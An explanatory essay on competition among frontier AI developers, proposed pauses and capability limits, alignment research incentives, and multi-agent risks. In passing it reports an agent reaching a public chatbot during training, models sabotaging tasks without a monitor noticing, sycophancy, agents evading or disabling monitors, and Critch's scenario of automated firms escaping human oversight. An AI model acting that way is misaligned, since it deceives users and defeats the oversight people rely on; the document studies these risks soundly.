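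A serious weakness of perplexity is that the score doesn't fall when developers improve models after this first stage of training, for instance by teaching them to reason step by step. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed most of the progress that OpenAI made until late 2025. The "other evaluations" would have to detect that kind of progress, but Altman and Brockman don't specify them.

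According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and several others. Developers use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. As models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in score would correspond to larger jumps in ability, so evenly spaced thresholds would become more permissive as the danger grew.

Pachocki set no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The essay of 30 November supplies neither, and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that it doesn't say who would verify compliance or what would happen after a breach. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details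 will matter a lot. For now, a company could endorse the proposal without knowing whether it would ever have to stop.

### Pauses, delays and releases in the autumn of 2026

Anthropic's largest step was to postpone pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its model weights (the trained parameters) and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was not good enough. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to move staff to security work and that it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

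In a footnote reported in Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, Amodei wrote that smaller-scale research was continuing during the delay and would recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it. Archimedes, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and be using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a blatant deception. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement alone whether the delay changed Anthropic's plans, because they don't know what it had planned for November.

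Anthropic also adopted a short version of the waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, which lets safety researchers use the best available model first. But some work, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, serves both safety and capability, and Anthropic decides whether that work is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait. A 14-day wait would still allow as many as 26 generations a year, so it couldn't contain a very fast feedback loop, though it might have some effect at present speeds. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times.

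Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one finished frontier model, and it paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. Altman and Brockman call this a "real competitive cost" and complain that they had to decide without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. Unlike Anthropic's delay, the pause followed safety problems. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that links the pause to a series of incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task.

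Meanwhile, Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker counted four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Google said that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the development that alarmed Amodei. The companies that paused also kept producing stronger models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 topped a public ranking in November, and OpenAI's perplexity graph that month included an internal model stronger than GPT-6.2.

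These months show that near-equal developers sometimes slow down without an agreement, which a strict prisoner's dilemma would rule out. The developers may still have acted from self-interest. A company whose agents keep escaping their limits has its own reasons to stop and fix them, and one whose model weights are poorly guarded risks losing what it has built. Neither company made its pause conditional on a rival's, so the autumn didn't test whether one developer's restraint leads others to hold back.

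### Where the designs differ

| Design | What it limits | What triggers the limit | Who lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing (Alaga and Schuett) | Training, deployment, access and publication, for the failed model and similar ones | A model fails tests for dangerous capabilities | Developers, once they reach the safety thresholds; who checks depends on the version |
| Waiting period in law (Amodei) | Use of a new model to improve future ones | The model is significantly more capable | It ends after 60 to 90 days unless an agency extends it |
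| Power to block (Amodei) | Training, internal use and release | Unacceptable risk to the public | The government |
| Limits on capability (OpenAI) | How capable models may become | A threshold based on perplexity and other tests | Nobody named; the developer must show sufficient safeguards |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Use of a new model to improve future ones, except for safety work | Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier | It ends after 14 days; Anthropic may lengthen it |
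| Anthropic's pretraining delay | The start of one large training run | Anthropic wants better security and alignment first | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | OpenAI's need for safety and security work | OpenAI |

A limit on release leaves the developer free to use the model for its own research, as with Mythos. The waiting period targets that internal use while letting the developer keep training and selling models. Developers would give up less than under a pause, so they might agree to it more easily. But it does not protect against a model that is dangerous as soon as it is trained, for example because someone could steal it.

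None of these designs directly limits computing power. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, would rather cap how much of it developers may use for AI research. A cap applies from the first day and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of whether a model is safe. If the government instead has to block particular models, he expects disputes over which models are safe, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle the question.

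The usual objection to compute limits is that developers keep learning to do more with the same machines. thezvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who prefers perplexity to compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from greater efficiency. A cap on research computing would partly answer the objection, because researchers need computers to find and test more efficient methods. Some gains would continue, so the cap would have to fall over time to hold progress at a steady rate.

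The last column of the table matters most when developers have similar capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI can each end their own restraint if a rival pulls ahead, and each knows the other can too. Under Amodei's proposed law, an agency would make that decision, so a developer could wait without worrying that a rival had secretly stopped waiting. Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that caution doesn't put a company at a disadvantage, but they don't say who would apply them.

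### How much delay is enough

The AI Futures Project thinks all of this is far too little, though Lifland supports most of Amodei's principles. In the group's model of AI progress, a 60 to 90 day wait that began in January 2027 and covered every improvement in the AI models would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. AI systems able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about three and a half to five months later than otherwise. The 14-day rule, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. All of these estimates are medians from wide distributions.

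Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining is estimated to move the frontier back by only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is small because research continues in the meantime, so the January run can use whatever Anthropic learned while it waited. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", but the two assessments concern different effects. The delay may put a product weeks behind its competitors while hardly changing when dangerous capabilities arrive. Its main purpose was to secure the model and align it better before training began, and six weeks of security work may be worth having even if the frontier moves back by only a few days.

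If the low estimate is right, the delay also sacrificed less research progress than it seemed to. A near-equal developer that loses only a few days of progress by postponing a training run can do so without an agreement. Delaying progress by months or years would require developers to stop or sharply reduce research, and the competitive problem applies fully to those measures.

Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

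Amodei rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are too great to give up, and that it is possible to build AI safely. If he stopped believing the last of these, he writes, Anthropic would stop. He also argues that a pause in 2023 would have wasted the extra time, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful systems go wrong. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so he now wants to slow down while continuing to build and study them.

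His first reason is an argument against stopping alone, so it doesn't apply to a verifiable stop that China joined. thezvi complains that Amodei never says whether he would want an indefinite pause on those terms. Any argument against such a pause would have to come from his other two reasons, and thezvi says Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely or how he would notice if he were wrong.

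RogerDearnaley, another reader of StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic's position with made-up numbers. In the example, things have an 80 percent chance of going well if your company builds the technology quickly and a 60 percent chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would lower the chance by 20 points, so it makes sense to carry on while asking for a rule that slows everyone. But every developer can believe it is the safest, and at most one can be right. If they all believe it, none of them stops. Developers who reason this way should still welcome a common rule, because it would let them slow down without handing the work to someone they trust less.

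The remaining disagreement between Amodei and the AI Futures Project is mostly about how long safety work needs. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks safety work needs many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and doubts that using AI to speed up alignment research will shorten that to a year or two.

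## The view that alignment research comes first, however many developers there are

People who put alignment research first start from the premise that a slowdown by developers, however long, only helps if someone uses the extra time to find out how to make a powerful AI system safe. They are mostly concerned with intent alignment, which means that a system tries to do what its operator wants.

In 2021, the researcher Steven Byrnes argued that alignment research was a top priority whether the transition to powerful AI was sudden with a single winner or slow with many competitors, though a world of many developers also needed some work of its own. He was replying to someone who had long expected the sudden transition, had come to think the slow one more likely, and no longer knew what to prioritise. Byrnes acknowledged a conflict of interest, since he does alignment research himself.

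One of Byrnes's reasons was how long a solution could take. People can have faulty software for years without knowing how to fix it. Once someone finds a fix, every important developer has to accept that it is worth using, which he thought could take years or even decades more. If the research took eight years and acceptance took another four, a ten-year transition would be two years too short.

He also hoped that alignment researchers could work out early which approach to AGI was safest, so that others could favour it. He counted about a dozen research programmes that might lead to AGI, but nearly all frontier developers now build on large language models, so this reason has weakened.

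Byrnes recognised that a permanent ban on AGI is an exception to the claim that agreements are useless without a solution, because it would not require anyone to know how to align AGI. He thought such a ban might be necessary, but possible only if people started working towards it while AGI was still very far off.

The questioner replied that the technical problem gets easier when developers have more than one attempt, while the problems of competition get harder. Byrnes agreed, though he preferred "less hard" to "easier". Another participant expected small accidents to frighten customers and regulators, which would give companies a reason to invest in safety. Both benefits depend on early failures that people notice and survive, so a system that hid its faults until it was powerful would provide neither.

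### Why safety has to be cheap

Byrnes wanted the alignment tax, the extra time and resources needed to make a system safe, to be as close to zero as possible. He thought developers might all make their systems safe if it took only 1 percent more training time, since they want to control their own systems and avoid lawsuits. He was much less hopeful about a method that needed 100 times the computing power and three more years of testing.

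Suppose five developers each run a 10 percent risk of a serious accident with their next model. An accident would cost the developer the equivalent of 50 weeks of progress in repairs, lawsuits and lost customers. One safety method takes two weeks and cuts the risk to 2 percent. Another takes six months and removes the risk entirely. A developer that considers only its own losses adopts a method if

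weeks of delay < reduction in risk × weeks lost in an accident.

The two-week method saves each developer 0.08 × 50 = 4 weeks on average, so all five adopt it. The six-month method saves 0.10 × 50 = 5 weeks but takes 26, so none of them adopts it. With no method in use, the chance of at least one accident is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). The two-week method is weaker but prevents more accidents because developers use it, which lowers that chance to about 10 percent.

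A single developer that has a year's lead and is willing to use it should choose the six-month method, which leaves no risk. Five near-equal developers under a common rule should also choose it. Methods that take little time matter most when there is neither a clear leader nor an agreement.

The example is favorable to self-interest because it assumes that the developer bears a large loss. If most of the harm fell on other people and the developer lost only ten weeks, the two-week method would save the developer less than one week, so no developer would adopt even that method.

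The method also has to reach the other developers. If only one of the five uses the two-week method, the chance of at least one accident falls only from 41 to 36 percent. A method that depends on the details of one company's models may not help the others even if they hear about it. The method must also be ready quickly. The lead changes hands so often that, by the end of a year-long study of one model, several others may have overtaken it.

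### A safety method that spread

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is probably the clearest example of a method that met these conditions. People compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it partly to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down.

Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). The extra training took less than 2 percent as much computing power as GPT-3's original training. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Other companies adopted the method because it improved their products as well as their models' behavior.

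Few safety methods have that advantage. Human feedback also helps less with work too complicated for people to check, and it rewards answers that people like, which may be one reason models flatter their users.

### Testing one another's models

Companies can also share what they find wrong with each other's systems. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Each relaxed some of the external filters that would have interfered with the tests.

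*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. The researchers tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) alongside Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the largest test, a version of Claude invented situations, played the other people in them and talked to the model being tested for up to 80 turns. Another copy of Claude then scored the conversation.

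They found no model "egregiously misaligned". OpenAI's o3 often matched or outperformed Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks. All the models except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, and every model sometimes went along with a user's apparent delusions.

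OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. On questions meant to provoke false answers, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up answers more often.

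These results are a poor basis for ranking the models, as both companies warned. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6 percent of conversations, almost certainly because Anthropic had built its test software for Claude. The Claude models were much better at sabotaging a task without a monitor noticing, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to software that did not preserve a model's hidden reasoning between turns. OpenAI reused some prompts that its testers had designed to defeat its own models. The Claude judge usually couldn't see which model it was scoring, but it may still have favoured answers that resembled its own.

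The exercise gave each company a second opinion, but it is weaker evidence that safety methods spread between companies. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on, and it credited some of GPT-5's improvement to one of its own training techniques. Both companies had newer models by the time they published their results in late August.

Bowman and colleagues expected such joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take a lot of work to organise. If five companies tested one another, they would need 20 evaluations, whereas each could run a published set of tests on its own models. Anthropic has released several of its tests for that purpose, and OpenAI called for more standard test software. However, a developer can train its models to pass a published test, and it is harder to train them to pass a rival's private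 one.

### What has followed

OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to a second round of testing, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* in September 2026. The companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year, according to a summary on a Chinese financial news site, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each company would have tested the other's commercial models and kept none of the data. The agreement would have excluded unreleased models, so the tests could not have caught a problem before release or during a company's internal use.

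Accounts of what happened next conflict. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* described the talks as still under way, while Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026) said the companies had dropped the deal after it reached the contract stage. Neither company appears to have published results from a second exchange.

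Commercial rivalry is one possible obstacle, because competitors can also use the access that testers need. Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in the same month that the 2025 results came out, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms by using Claude while building new GPT models.

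The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, offers a more regular channel. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. A warning that a certain attack works can help every member and does little harm to the member that gives it. But members share this information confidentially, so outsiders can't easily judge how much they exchange or whether anyone changes a model as a result. Developers outside the Forum may not receive these warnings.

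Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in September 2026 that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The three companies also plan a joint standards body, according to Stan (2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

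Publication remains the most open way to share alignment research. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes two papers from the autumn of 2026. In October OpenAI published work on detecting misaligned models, in which it tested its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable them. In November Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests can miss harm that develops over a conversation. Any developer can use such findings, but Kumari notes that much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that companies publish much of their work on alignment tests late or not at all.

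### Who pays for shared safety work

Safety work that helps many companies raises the question of who should pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models part of this question. An upstream provider sells access to a language model, and several competing firms build products on it. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm then decides how much safety work to add, and the firms compete for customers.

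Tsoy measures safety work by the amount of training data that goes into it. If the provider uses n data points and a firm adds k of its own, the firm's effective amount is

k + n^ρ.

The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data suits a firm's task less well than the firm's own. The firm's cost per unit of output is then

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β,

where a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b is the size of the avoidable cost of accidents and β describes how quickly more data reduces it.

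Each firm adds data until the next point costs more than it saves. Suppose ρ is one half and the firm stops at an effective amount of 100. If the provider uses 1,600 data points, they count as 40 and the firm adds 60. If the provider uses 6,400, they count as 80 and the firm adds only 20. The product is equally safe in both cases, even though the provider used four times as much data in the second. More work by the provider makes the product safer only beyond 10,000 points, when the firm has stopped adding data.

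Making safety work cheaper has a different effect. The firm's stopping point is

(βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where A is how strongly its profit depends on its costs and λ is the price of a data point. If β is 1 and the price halves, the stopping point rises from 100 to about 141. Firms do less when someone else does the work for them, but they do more when the work gets cheaper.

The provider may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose some safety work costs it 12 and is worth 10 to each of two firms. The total benefit is 20, so the work is worth doing. But the provider has to pay for it before negotiating the fees, and if each firm then hands over half its gain, the provider gets back only 10. The firms would be better off jointly paying the provider to do the work, but each negotiates alone. As long as the firms are adding their own safety work to the provider's,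 the shortfall mostly wastes money, because they repeat work the provider could have done once for everyone. If the provider would otherwise have gone beyond the point where the firms stop, the products also end up less safe.

Competition between the firms, by contrast, generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. But stronger competition can also reduce investment in safety by leaving the firms with less profit to protect.

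Tsoy finds that a required minimum level of safety never lowers total investment, although a very strict minimum could drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies raise investment at public expense. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost on.

Frontier developers are the upstream providers in this analysis. Tsoy sketches an extension with several providers, in which their number affects fees but not safety investment, provided that firms find it costly to switch. These providers don't race to build more capable models, though, and the whole analysis leaves out catastrophic risk. It covers faults that hurt a firm's reputation or bring penalties, which customers and regulators give companies a reason to prevent. A catastrophe would mostly harm people who have no contract with any company in the chain. Funders of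 alignment research that every developer can use would capture an even smaller share of its benefit, which is an argument for governments and charities to pay for some of it.

### Whether cheaper safety just buys speed

Tsoy's firms take less care when their provider takes more, and a developer might respond similarly when safety research succeeds. If the developer is going slowly because it fears a disaster, a method that makes disaster less likely also gives it a reason to speed up.

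Suppose a developer chooses a speed, v, and its yearly risk of disaster is d × v², so that doubling the speed quadruples the risk. It gains 10 a year for each unit of speed and would lose 100 in a disaster. Its expected payoff per year is

10v − 100dv².

If d is 5 percent, the best speed is 1 and the yearly risk is 5 percent. If a safety method halves d, the best speed rises to 2 and the yearly risk to 10 percent. The developer then reaches in one year a level of capability that would have taken two. The total risk of getting there is about 10 percent in both cases, because the developer uses the whole safety gain to go faster.

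The history of human feedback gives the objection some support. The method helped turn language models into products that ordinary people could use, including ChatGPT, whose success drew money and competitors into the field. Paul Christiano, who led early work on the method and has disputed with Andrew Critch how much of the problem alignment covers, defended it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that human feedback did not speed up progress much, because companies had other ways to make the models useful. He added that without it, people would have underestimated the models for longer, and change would have been more abrupt when they found out. Both claims are hard to test because we can't observe what would have happened without the method.

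A stronger reply is that the gain disappears only if the developer is able to speed up. If chips and staff limit it to a speed of 1, halving d cuts the total risk from about 10 percent to about 5. Near-equals in an all-out race are already going as fast as they can, so they would keep most of the benefit. The objection applies better to developers that hold back out of fear. A speed limit like the one Amodei proposes would preserve the gain for them, so pacing and alignment research are more useful together than separately.

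Neither reply helps if the method doesn't work as well as developers believe. If they think it has halved d when it has changed nothing, they double their speed and the yearly risk rises to 20 percent. The total risk of reaching the same capability doubles, from about 10 percent to 20. If a cheap method spread to every developer, they would all make this mistake at the same time.

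## The view that interactions between AI systems need their own research

If every developer used a safety method that worked, each AI system would do what its own operator wants. But operators want different things, and some researchers think the harm their systems could do together needs its own study. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. If the town has 20 restaurants with ten tables each, ten people with such assistants would take all 200 tables, and nobody else could book dinner even though each assistant was serving its user well.

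Restaurants could stop this by charging a deposit. Researchers who hold this view worry about cases where the harm is far greater and nobody changes the rules in time.

### Critch's production web

The researcher Andrew Critch made the best-known version of the argument in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He told several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person, company or machine is the cause. The first is about what he calls the production web:

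1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning, and competing companies turn it into software that advises managers.
2. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work. Companies that automate less fall behind, so the rest automate more.
3. Mostly automated companies in construction, materials, property and utilities trade with one another and with robotic factories. Eventually they need nothing from companies outside this network.
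4. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including work on the management software itself. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, with generous payoffs.
5. The companies sell people a great wealth of very cheap goods. They also switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow for them, which leaves regulators with little to audit.
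6. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. The courts can't help, because competition law looks for harm to consumers and consumers are doing well.
7. People finally agree that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, but they now depend on the companies and can't shut them down. Production gradually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

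Critch then changed who does what in the story, but the ending stayed the same. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to relax theirs too or lose influence.

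He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning a process among many agents that tends to finish no matter which agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because a walker who wanders off will catch up with the others, and agent-agnostic because anyone can lead. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else may be easier than persuading one member to leave.

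Such a process usually has a feedback loop that keeps it going. In the production web, the loop is competition, which replaces slow companies with faster ones. If a government shut down one company or aligned its systems better, another company would take its place. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure and give companies better ways to cooperate, as well as align individual systems. He would welcome a process of this kind that protected people, such as a market in which private regulators compete to keep up with technology.

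Critch wrote the endings, so getting the same one after every change is not evidence that it would happen. But the stories do make his claim precise enough to dispute.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano asked why any of these companies would want to maximise production if their AI systems served the shareholders. A company run by aligned systems would also automate, trade and invest as fast as it could, but it would spend the proceeds on what its owners wanted. If food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. Its automated chief executive would explain the danger to the board. Christiano argued that if the owners of every company lose their wealth and then their lives, the companies' AI systems were misaligned in the ordinary sense.

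Critch replied by describing how a board might lose control through a series of small decisions. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that the company is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer of them. The automated executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to carry on anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to agree to stop.

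Christiano would still call that system misaligned, because it keeps its owners happy with each decision while taking them further from what they really want. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree. He pointed out that 0.9999 is very close to 1, but 0.9999 to the millionth power is practically zero. A system that makes each decision correctly with that probability will make about 100 mistakes in a million decisions.

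Christiano and Critch disagree partly about a word, but mainly about how much it costs a competing company to keep serving human values. Christiano thinks it costs so little that competition would take an extremely long time to eliminate the companies that do it. He estimated that if everyone else saved 99 percent of their income and you saved 95 percent, your share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is closer to a third, which helps his case.) Critch agrees that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but he thinks the cost is high during the transition, when companies that drop human oversight can act faster and their rivals copy them to keep up.

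The outcome depends heavily on how much human oversight slows a company's growth. Suppose two companies start out equal, and one drops oversight and doubles in size every year. If oversight makes the other company 1 percent smaller each year than it would have been, it still has over 47 percent of their combined business after ten years. If oversight limits it to growing 50 percent a year, it ends up with about 5 percent. Christiano expects something like the first case and Critch fears something like the second, but neither had a measurement to settle the question.

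They also disagreed about which parts of the economy would cooperate. Critch expected the parts of each company focused only on production to become very good at making deals with one another, better than people are at protecting values that are harder to specify. Christiano saw no reason to expect this, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese competitor would lose out to one that sold them. Critch answered that automated companies could negotiate quickly and charge each other less when both would gain. That explains why they would trade a lot, but it doesn't answer Christiano's objection, because companies that served their owners would make the same deals.

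Carl Shulman, another participant, thought governments would step in. A few of them control most of the world's economic and military power, and honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that the current course would kill everyone, leaders included. He concluded that reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk. Critch was less confident. His personal guess was a 10 percent or greater chance of human extinction this century through a race to the bottom between two or more cultures, compared with at most about 3 percent for a takeover by a single agent.

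A further reply to Shulman adapted another of Critch's stories, about a sudden war. Two countries let AI systems make their military decisions. The systems honestly but wrongly advise that a threat of automatic retaliation will keep the peace. A false alarm then starts a war that moves too fast for people to stop. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand such decisions to systems so bad at predicting the consequences. The answer was that leaders might see the systems excel at other tasks and assume they were good at this one too.

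This is a better argument for separate research than the production web. The systems' flaw is that they are bad at dealing with an opponent. None of them deceives anyone or pursues aims of its own, so they could all pass a test for misalignment.

### When two fair rules collide

Cooperative AI is the research programme that studies such faults. It looks for ways to build AI systems that help people and each other achieve shared gains they might otherwise miss. Bargaining is a central topic because two agents that both want a deal can still fail to make one.

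Two companies, A and B, have AI agents that must divide 100 from a joint project. Each agent states its claim, and if the claims add up to more than 100, both companies get nothing. Company A contributed 60 percent of the work, and its developer trained the agent to divide money by contribution. B's developer trained its agent to divide money equally. A's agent therefore claims 60 and B's claims 50. The claims add up to 110, so both companies get nothing. Each cell of the table lists A's share first.

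| | B's agent divides by contribution | B's agent divides equally |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent divides by contribution** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |
| **A's agent divides equally** | 50, 40 | 50, 50 |

Both rules are reasonable, and each is an equilibrium when both agents follow it. If A's agent claims 60, B's agent does best to claim 40, since claiming more would bring it nothing. If A's agent claims 50, B's does best to claim 50. The deal collapses only because each agent is following a strategy from a different equilibrium. Clifton (2020) calls this the equilibrium-selection problem in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*.

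Neither developer would find the fault by testing its agent against a copy of itself, because A's agent would settle on 60–40 every time and B's on 50–50. Clifton concludes that developers can't judge whether an agent is safe without knowing how the agents it will meet were designed, including the standards of fairness they use.

The developers can avoid this failure by agreeing on a rule before they release the agents. If they choose equality, A's agent claims 50 and the companies get 50 each. If they choose contribution, A gets 60 and B gets 40. A prefers the second rule and B the first, but a company that gives way loses only 10, while in a collapse A loses at least 50 and B at least 40. If neither will give way, they can have both agents follow the same coin toss each time, which gives A 55 and B 45 on average. A rule that every developer adopts also saves them from negotiating in pairs.

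Clifton suggests that the developers could limit their agreement to how their agents will bargain when the stakes are highest. They would still need to choose the bargaining rule carefully. Under one simple rule, the agents would shrink their claims in proportion whenever the total exceeded 100, so claims of 60 and 50 would become about 54.5 and 45.5. But B's agent, which claimed 50, could then raise its claim to 100 and receive 62.5, so every agent would soon learn to claim everything.

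Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested the problem with simple learning agents in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. In one game, two agents get nothing unless they both choose the same one of two options. The first option gives them 4 and 1, and the second gives them 2 each. An agent that wants the highest total prefers the first option (5 against 4), while an agent that wants the worse-off player to get the most prefers the second (2 against 1). A third rule, which multiplies the two payoffs, favours tossing a coin to pick the option, because the average payoffs are then 3 and 1.5 and their product is 4.5, compared with 4 for either option alone.

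In games with only one cooperative outcome, such as the prisoner's dilemma, agents typically cooperated even when trained separately. In the bargaining games, separately trained agents did slightly worse when they shared an idea of fairness and much worse when they didn't.

Stastny and colleagues then built agents that knew several fairness rules and could switch when a partner seemed to be following a different one. These agents failed to coordinate only when they had no rule in common. But their flexibility made them easy to exploit. If A's agent accepts either rule and B's accepts only equality, they will always settle on 50–50. A's developer then has a reason to make its agent stubborn too, and if both agents are stubborn, they again get nothing. Better design by one developer therefore can't fully solve the problem, which strengthens the case for an agreement between the developers.

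These agents were far simpler than today's language models, and each had exact information about what its partner stood to gain. Language models can discuss a disagreement before they act, which should help when both sides are honest but will help less when each side gains by exaggerating what it needs.

### Promises, threats and mistaken beliefs

A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others have good reason to believe, usually because going back on it would be impossible or would leave the one who made it much worse off. Two developers in a prisoner's dilemma could escape it if each could bind itself to be cautious as long as the other was. AI agents might be better than people at making such commitments, because in principle one agent could inspect another's code to see what it would do. Hammond and colleagues note that most results on this are still theoretical. Competitors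 have reason not to show one another their code, so researchers are looking for ways to prove a commitment without revealing the rest of the system.

The same ability makes threats more dangerous. Clifton describes a case in which one agent demands payment and threatens to harm the other if it refuses. With made-up numbers, say that the payment is 30 and the attack would cost the target 100. The target doesn't know whether the attacker has truly bound itself to follow through. Paying is the better choice if

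probability that the attacker is committed × 100 > 30,

so the target should pay if it thinks the probability is above 30 percent.

If the target thinks the probability is 20 percent, it refuses. But if the attacker mistakenly believes the target's estimate is 50 percent, it expects the target to pay, so it commits itself and makes the threat. The target refuses, the attack goes ahead and both are worse off. If both had known that they shared an estimate of 20 percent, the attacker would have foreseen the refusal and made no threat. If they had shared an estimate of 50 percent, the target would have paid.

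Clifton therefore wants developers to agree on how their agents will form such estimates from evidence that both can see. Averaging the estimates that the agents report isn't enough, because the target gains by appearing more sceptical than it is. A shared estimate prevents the attack but not the threat. If the shared estimate is 50 percent, the threat succeeds, which would encourage more threats, so developers may also need to limit the commitments that agents can make.

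More data won't always correct a mistaken belief. In *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, Clifton discusses cases where several explanations of another agent's behaviour fit the evidence about equally well. For example, an agent that has never carried out a threat may have been bluffing, or it may be that no one has ever refused its demands.

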